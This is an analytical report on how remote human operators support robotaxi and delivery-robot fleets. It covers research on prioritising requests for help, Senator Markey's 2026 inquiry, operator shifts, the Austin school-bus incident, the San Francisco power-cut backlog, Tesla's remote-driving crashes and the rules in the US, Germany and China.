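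*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score at each time step and sends a free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that isn't already being helped. The supervisor must stay with that robot for a minimum time. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free. The best version put failed robots first, then uncertain ones, then those likely to fail. At the start of training, however, it left failed robots idle and used the supervisors to teach the others, because restarting a failed robot takes human time but provides no example of how to do the task.

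The researchers measured success per unit of human time, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people. With 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, their method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. The supervisors were also simulated. They were perfectly aware of every robot and needed no time to switch between them. When two people helped four real robot arms push blocks, the advantage was small. One reason was that people chose freely between equally good pushes, so the robots remained uncertain even when they did not need help.

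Evidence that training a robot reduces its later need for help is encouraging but mixed. In ThriftyDAgger's ring task, the supervisor's corrective actions fell from about 44 per successful attempt during training to 21 afterwards, but calls for help rose from 0.9 to 1.4. When a real surgical robot routed a cable around pegs, calls fell from 1.4 to 0.4 and actions from 15 to 1.5. Training could therefore shorten a control room's calls without making them less frequent.

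Collecting data can also conflict with saving operator attention. *ARMADA* treats a busier operator as a good sign, since more time spent intervening produces more training examples. Its robots succeeded more often after successive rounds of deployment and retraining, but a company that wants fewer requests would have to accept the operator time spent on those rounds in the hope of needing less later. It should also check the examples before using them, because a novice's mistake of sending one robot into a narrow passage, which wastes a few minutes, could be repeated by the whole fleet if the software learns from it.

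### When people had to follow the queue

All these methods assume that a person will work equally well on whichever robot the software chooses. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested that assumption in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, which reports two experiments with 30 people each. Participants searched a simulated building for disaster victims through the robots' cameras and freed robots that got into difficulty.

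The first experiment used six robots whose problems were all equally hard, so the order of repairs should not have mattered. Some sessions had no alarms, some showed every alarm, and some showed only the oldest alarm until the participant had dealt with it. Participants found about as many victims in all three conditions. But victims who had appeared on camera waited a total of 1,303 seconds for attention when participants could see every alarm and choose, compared with 1,548 seconds when they had to take the oldest alarm first and 1,559 seconds when there were no alarms.

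In the second experiment, eight robots had four kinds of problems, some quicker to solve than others. Always showing participants the quickest repair should have let them complete the most repairs.

| | All alarms, free choice | Quickest repair only | Oldest alarm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims on camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Marks where there was no victim | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
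| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |

Showing participants the quickest repair was no better for solving problems than letting them choose which robot to help, although it was probably better than showing them the oldest alarm (the difference just missed significance). When participants chose for themselves, they overlooked more victims and felt more frustrated, perhaps because choosing took attention away from the cameras.

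Lewis and colleagues offer two explanations. People may switch tasks less efficiently when they have not chosen to switch, and they lose situation awareness if the next robot is somewhere unfamiliar. Alternatively, the queue may have conflicted with what participants were planning to do, so they used it less. The researchers later checked whether people who chose for themselves had picked robots closer together. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* reports no significant difference in distance between free choice and either forced queue. Straight-line distance is a crude measure, though, since robots on opposite sides of a wall may be close together but share no landmarks.

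Participants who had to follow the queue could not choose a robot or see which others needed help, so the experiments do not separate the effects of these two restrictions. A screen that recommended one robot and still listed the rest might avoid much of the loss.

### Assign or recommend?

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, concluded that computed priorities should "guide rather than dictate". Their model predicts how well a team would do if the operator helped robots in a different order, but it assumes that the new order would not change how long the operator takes to switch between robots or how well each intervention works. Lewis's results give reason to doubt this assumption. A small error in the model can also make its "best" order a poor one, and an operator may notice something the model leaves out.

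Operators don't choose reliably without help either. In the maze task that Crandall and Cummings used earlier, 16 people supervised teams of different sizes. With eight robots, they could have left two idle and scored about as well as they did with six, but only three people did. The others tended to send too many robots into the maze, then had to rush them out in the last minute.

Automatic assignment probably suits remote assistance better than it suited Lewis's participants. They were searching for victims through all the robots' cameras, so each forced switch interrupted other work. An operator who only answers calls finishes one case before taking the next, and has to understand a new situation whichever robot comes next. With hundreds of robots, nobody could compare every request. Assignment is also safer for a robot stopped in a dangerous place, because an operator who prefers easy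 cases might leave it waiting.

For a small fleet that the operator also monitors, a recommendation is better. The software can put the most valuable request at the top, show the reason ("blocking five robots"), and leave the others visible. The operator can then handle two robots stuck at the same closed street together, even if the software ranked them far apart.

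## How do commercial fleets use remote operators, and how has this failed?

Most American robotaxi companies limit their operators to remote assistance and leave the driving to the software. Much of what the public has learned about these control rooms comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff in February 2026. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and the other six run passenger vehicles or develop the software for them. Markey published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the replies and adds figures from later correspondence.

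| Company | What operators may do | One-way latency | Where operators work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No figure | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | United States |
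| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | No figure | Texas, California |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Tesla is the exception, because its operators can take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving. The software then limits them to 10 miles an hour. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort, for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to fetch it. Waymo has built a similar tool for a car stuck beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained operator can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

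Senator Markey's office objects that each company has in effect set its own latency limit. It cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay made remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Even May Mobility's worst-case delay of half a second matters little when operators only give the vehicle advice. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows remote driving, gave no latency figure and states only that its software checks the connection before it accepts direct control.

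The senator's other main objection is that about half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The extra 100 milliseconds is a weak reason for concern. The licences are a stronger one, because an operator who interprets a road sign for a car needs to know what the sign means where the car is driving. Waymo replies that it trains these operators in local road rules, retrains them every six months and has a team in the United States handle collisions. Comparing the two groups' error rates would settle the question, but neither Waymo nor the senator's office gives them.

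### Why a Waymo operator does not supervise 43 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 operators on duty at any time, or about 43 cars per operator. Operators respond to individual requests instead of watching the fleet or looking after assigned cars. When a car sends a request, software passes it to a free operator with the right certificate, who answers it and returns to the pool. The operator's next request may come from a different city.

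Many of the 3,000 cars were also parked, charging or being cleaned. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or a combined 24,000 miles every hour. If a car averages 15 miles an hour in city traffic, about 1,600 were moving at a typical moment, or 23 for each operator.

A better measure is operator time per ride. Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week, or 2,400 an hour, while its 70 operators supplied 4,200 minutes of duty time an hour, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. The time spent helping cars must be lower, because this figure also includes idle time, cleanliness checks, and the work of the team that handles collisions. It is also a weekly average, so it doesn't show how much operator time is available per ride at busy times such as Friday evening.

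According to Waymo's letter, cars also resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before anyone responds. The cars seem to send requests early and cancel them often, which keeps waiting times short but makes the number of requests a poor measure of how much the fleet depends on people.

### What the companies would not disclose

All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their operators step in. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests was not a meaningful measure and that competitors could learn from it. The first argument is reasonable, given how many requests its cars withdraw, but it supports publishing a different measure, such as operator minutes per vehicle-hour, which Waymo did not offer. May Mobility warned that its figures could mislead because companies count sessions differently.

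In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles, such as something blocking a lane. That share fell to about 6 per cent after the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid objects.

The smaller share of requests about obstacles could mean a huge saving of operator time or none at all. Suppose that in 2022 the cars made 100 requests over some distance, 90 of them about obstacles, and that obstacles now account for 6 per cent. If there are still ten requests about other things, the total has fallen to about 11, and requests about obstacles have nearly vanished. But if the total is still 100, 94 requests are now about other things, and the operators are as busy as before. Motional presents the change as progress, and its software has very probably improved, but it withheld the total number of requests over a given distance, which is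 needed to tell these cases apart.

### Shifts and breaks

Four of the letters give details of working hours.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and further breaks, away from the desk |
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus half an hour for lunch |
| Tesla | 7½ hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus half an hour for lunch |
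| Waymo | Typically 9 hours | Operators can log out when tired, and the software reassigns their work |

May Mobility's frequent breaks fit the research on vigilance best. Aurora's schedule looks riskier because its operators work through the night in 12-hour shifts, and a truck on a clear motorway may need no help for hours. The company requires fatigue-management training and lets operators report tiredness without penalty, but an operator who is bored and slow to react may not feel tired enough to do so.

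Waymo also relies on operators to notice their own fatigue, although it makes breaks easy to take. It judges operators on correctness and handling time. If an operator makes a mistake, Waymo immediately revokes their certificate, and they must retrain before answering live requests again. This gives operators a strong reason to be careful if Waymo finds the mistakes, but it checks a sample of cases and might miss a wrong answer that led to no complaint.

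None of the companies reports error rates by hour of the shift. With logs of every session, they could easily check whether operators answer more slowly or less accurately in the ninth or twelfth hour.

### One operator and twenty delivery robots

Woowa Brothers' delivery robots in Seoul provide a rough check of the fan-out formula. Lee reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their level at launch. If each intervention takes as long as before, an operator should be able to handle about eight times as many robots. Each operator originally handled two or three, so the formula predicts 16 to 24, consistent with the company's figure of more than 20.

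However, the formula uses time rather than deliveries, and deliveries have become quicker, with the time from dispatch to pickup falling by 17 per cent between March 2025 and October 2026. Interventions per hour of delivery have therefore fallen to roughly a seventh of their earlier level, and the formula predicts a fan-out of 13 to 20, which is still close.

The agreement may be partly luck. When operators still watched every robot, they were limited by how many video feeds a person can follow, which the formula does not describe. The newer figure of "more than 20" robots per operator may only reflect the size of the fleet, which has a little over 20 robots in total, and nobody has shown that the same operator would struggle with 40.

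Most of the robots are also standing still at any given time. The fleet covers 7,000 kilometres a month, operating 14 hours a day, which is roughly 17 kilometres an hour for all the robots combined. If each robot drives at 5 kilometres an hour, only three or four are moving on average. An operator with 20 robots therefore has far fewer than 20 that could get into difficulty at any moment, and a busier service with the same robots would need more operators.

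The finding that the robots cover 99.2 per cent of their distance without intervention has a similar gap. Driving the remaining 56 kilometres at 5 kilometres an hour would take an operator about 11 hours a month, less than 3 per cent of the time the service runs. But operators also spend time approving routes, and this barely affects the 99.2 per cent figure because a robot waiting at a kerb for approval covers no distance.

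Serve Robotics, an American company with more than 2,000 delivery robots, announced new navigation software in December 2026. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that the early rollout cut interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than half in crowded places. The effect on operator time there depends on whether interventions fell by a third per hour or per kilometre. If they fell by a third per kilometre and the robots now cover 50 percent more kilometres each hour, operators would get as many calls per hour as before. Each robot would deliver more, but the company could not assign more robots to each operator.

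Before that announcement, Serve had disclosed no rate of remote assistance for its deliveries, according to BTW Media. Sherwood News does quote the company's estimate that its robots could navigate over 80 per cent of their environment autonomously. Unlike the 99.2 per cent from Seoul, which is a share of distance, this is a share of places. A robot may do nearly all its driving in the places it can handle, so the lower figure does not show that Serve's robots are much worse.

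Serve's rival Coco Robotics started with the opposite approach. Its operators drove the robots with game controllers, according to Sherwood News. The company therefore paid for an operator's full attention throughout each trip.

### Who else keeps the fleet moving?

Ratios of vehicles to remote operators don't count the staff who attend to vehicles in person. If Motional's operators cannot solve a problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send field staff. Waymo's collision team arranges towing. Waymo says its remote operators are a relatively small part of the workforce behind its fleet, which also includes mechanics and the people who prepare cars for passengers.

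Counting even a modest number of field workers would lower the ratio of cars to people on duty. If Waymo had one field worker on duty for every 50 cars, that would add 60 people and reduce the ratio from 43 to 23. The true number of field workers may be higher or lower. A company with few remote operators and many recovery crews can look more automated than one with many operators and few crews, although the second may need fewer people overall.

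Some of the helpers do not work for the company. In its letter, Tesla justifies remote driving partly on the grounds that the car would otherwise have to wait for a first responder or an employee to move it. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 left Waymo cars in need of towing. Later that month, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, gave developers until the end of July to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews.

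Pavement robots get help from passers-by. Rojas cites a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck delivery robot to free it. The company pays nothing for this help. If the robot starts moving again before it calls for an operator, the company's records may count the trip as fully autonomous.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The seven companies told Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox made the strongest claim, saying that even if an operator's picture were out of date, its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". An incident in Austin, Texas, shows why such a promise is hard to keep.

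The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane road with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, which in Texas means traffic in both directions must wait. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

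A Waymo sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by, the operator answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind the Waymo followed, and nobody was hurt.

Markey's office asks whether the operator held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The NTSB places the operator in Novi, Michigan, so they were not one of the staff in the Philippines. Latency is also an unlikely cause, because the bus's arms were out when the Waymo stopped and still out when it left. A picture delayed by a fraction of a second would probably still have shown them.

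It is not known why the operator answered "No," and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Four drivers ignored the bus, which could have made its signals appear to be off. The operator may also have answered before understanding the scene, much as Graf's participants felt ready to take over too soon. Waymo's exchanges with operators typically last only seconds.

How the incident bears on the companies' assurance depends on the kind of advice involved. Waymo's letter describes software that refuses an unsafe path, for example by waiting for a cyclist who is about to enter it. That check compares the suggested path with what the car's sensors detect. On Oltorf Street, the operator gave a false answer to the car's question rather than suggesting a path, and the road ahead was clear. The car could not reliably check the answer against its own perception, because it had asked about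 something its perception had left unclear.

The bus incident, like the puddle in Schrank's experiment, shows how blurred the line between assisting and driving is. Waymo's practices passed an outside audit against the AVSC's guidance on remote assistance in 2025. The software remained responsible for braking if a child had run out, but one word from the operator decided whether the car broke the law.

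The software would be safer if it accepted "Yes" from one operator but asked a second before acting on "No", because a wrong "No" can kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait briefly. If each operator were wrong once in a hundred times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in ten thousand. In practice they would look at the same pictures and sometimes make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller, but the question is rare enough that the second check would take little operator time.

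### How much of the school-bus problem was human?

Remote operators probably did not cause most of the illegal school bus passes by Waymo cars. Texas officials had counted at least 19 between the start of the school year and the company's recall in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo attributed them to a software defect and told NHTSA that it had finished updating its cars on 17 November. The remote operator gave the wrong answer eight weeks after that update.

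Further passes followed, including one on 25 March that Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but police do not cite every illegal pass.

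The recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on. Footage from a camera on the bus can't show whether a car did so without assistance or because a remote operator gave it a wrong answer. Only Waymo's logs can show that. Markey asked every company for a list of events in which remote assistance had played a part, but Waymo declined to provide one, so it is unclear whether the Austin case is the only one of its kind.

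Operators also do things after a crash that the software cannot. When a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, an operator in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to a separate NTSB account. The child had minor injuries. The car had braked by itself, and no remote operator could have reacted in time to do so.

### When a power cut made the cars ask together

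In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. According to Walford, nearly 1,600 Waymo cars stalled.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an operator to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and a burst of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in already jammed streets, which made the congestion worse. Waymo had introduced the confirmation as a precaution in its early days. It said it would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

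Average staffing figures don't show this kind of grouped demand. If 70 operators had been on duty, as in the following February, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, they could have handled 8,400 requests an hour, more than one for every dark traffic light the cars crossed all day. But if 1,600 cars had requested help at once, the last would have waited more than eleven minutes. The cars probably did not all stall at the same moment, which would have shortened the wait, but some operators would have lacked the right certificate, which would have lengthened it.

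A car that waits ten minutes in a junction may be safe for its passengers but still blocks a bus or a fire engine. Aurora told Markey that a truck's safety should not depend on whether an operator responds, because the truck can pull off the road by itself. That seems fair for one truck on a motorway, but the argument does not apply to hundreds of cars that stop in the same few streets, even if each one stops safely.

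Markey asked in his letter for the average and worst-case times between a car's request and a person's response. Waymo replied two months after the power cut that the average was a matter of seconds, but gave no worst case. The average was probably accurate, since a few hours of slow responses would hardly change an average over a year of rides.

Zoox says it tracks how busy its operators are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, transfers work to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. Reducing the fleet works well when demand builds up gradually, but in a sudden power cut the cars are already on the road, and sending them home takes them through more unlit traffic lights. Waymo's solution of having its cars send fewer unnecessary requests to operators addresses the cause better, provided the cars can assess a junction with unlit lights by themselves.

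### Crashes with a remote person at the wheel

Tesla has reported at least three crashes in which a remote driver was in control.

The first two crashes happened in Austin, each with a safety monitor and no passengers in the car. In July 2025, the car's software failed to move it forward and the monitor asked for help. The remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour (Electrek, 2026). In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote driver took over the stationary car, drove straight on and scraped a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour, according to the text of Tesla's report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The third car had stopped in a dead-end street in Houston. The remote driver steered it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles an hour, according to Walford.

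In each case the software had stopped the car, and a remote driver then drove it into a stationary object, without having to predict what a pedestrian would do. The drivers either did not see the obstacle or misjudged where the car's body would go. A display of the swept area should help to prevent both mistakes, although a low stump on a slope is a hard case for it. The reports do not describe what was on the drivers' screens.

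Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour would have permitted all three. If the round-trip delay is half a second, and the driver's reaction and the brakes take the 1.15 seconds that Hosseini allowed, a car travels 6.6 metres before it begins to slow at 9 miles an hour, but only 1.5 metres at 2 miles an hour. A limit close to walking pace would give a remote driver a much better chance of stopping for a fence. It would also add little time to a short recovery, since moving 20 metres takes 22 seconds at 2 miles an hour, compared with 5 seconds at 9.

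The Austin crashes also seem inconsistent with using remote driving only as a last resort. Tesla justifies remote driving in its letter as a way to avoid waiting for somebody to reach the car, but in Austin an employee was already inside. Tesla was testing its service and may have wanted to practise the procedure, but the reports don't give the reason.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts Tesla's fleet at about 1,000 cars, but Tesla has not published how often people drive them remotely, so it is impossible to calculate how often remote driving goes wrong. Three crashes in 100 remote drives would be alarming, while three in 100,000 might be better than the alternatives. Electrek counted 22 separate crash reports from Tesla's automated cars by July 2026, so the three crashes during remote driving make up about one in seven. In November, the critical blogger Motorhead counted five interventions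 by remote operators in the latest reports (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026), though an intervention that appears in a crash report did not necessarily cause the crash.

The official data made these crashes hard to find. Tesla kept its crash descriptions confidential until May 2026, when it released all 17 it had filed. Platform Aeronaut's summary of the barricade crash lists the automated driving system as engaged, although according to the description, a person was in control. Anyone counting crashes from that entry alone would have blamed the software. The Houston crash was the first for which Tesla listed the driver as "Remote (Commercial / Test)".

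### What the law requires

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, as Markey's office emphasises. Federal rules don't limit latency or the number of vehicles per operator, or specify which country operators must work in. Companies refer to voluntary guidance such as the AVSC's. NHTSA can order crash reports and investigate defects, which is how the Tesla and school-bus cases became public, but this happens after something has gone wrong. It also attached conditions to the exemption under which Zoox runs its purpose-built robotaxis, including operator training and reports to the agency.

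States fill part of the gap. California has its own training requirements for remote operators, and Nuro reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews each of the company's California operators before adding them to a permit.

Markey wants binding federal standards. A limit on latency, which his report discusses at length, would make sense for remote driving, but it would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin or the backlog in San Francisco. A reporting rule would address both failures more directly. Companies would have to report how often remote operators give wrong answers and how long cars wait for an answer, including on the companies' worst days.

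German law focuses on what the vehicle must be able to do. The country's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires each vehicle to have a human technical supervisor, who can approve a manoeuvre or switch the vehicle off. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The act sets no maximum latency in milliseconds and does not specify how many vehicles one person may supervise. Since December 2025, a five-year trial ordinance has also permitted remote driving with official approval.

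China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that allow driverless taxis to rely on remote safety operators in areas the city government has approved, with at least one operator for every three vehicles. Under that rule, Waymo would need 1,000 operators on duty instead of 70 with all 3,000 of its cars in service. Most of them would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day, which is expensive and bad for vigilance. But in a power cut, they could answer 1,600 half-minute requests in one minute.
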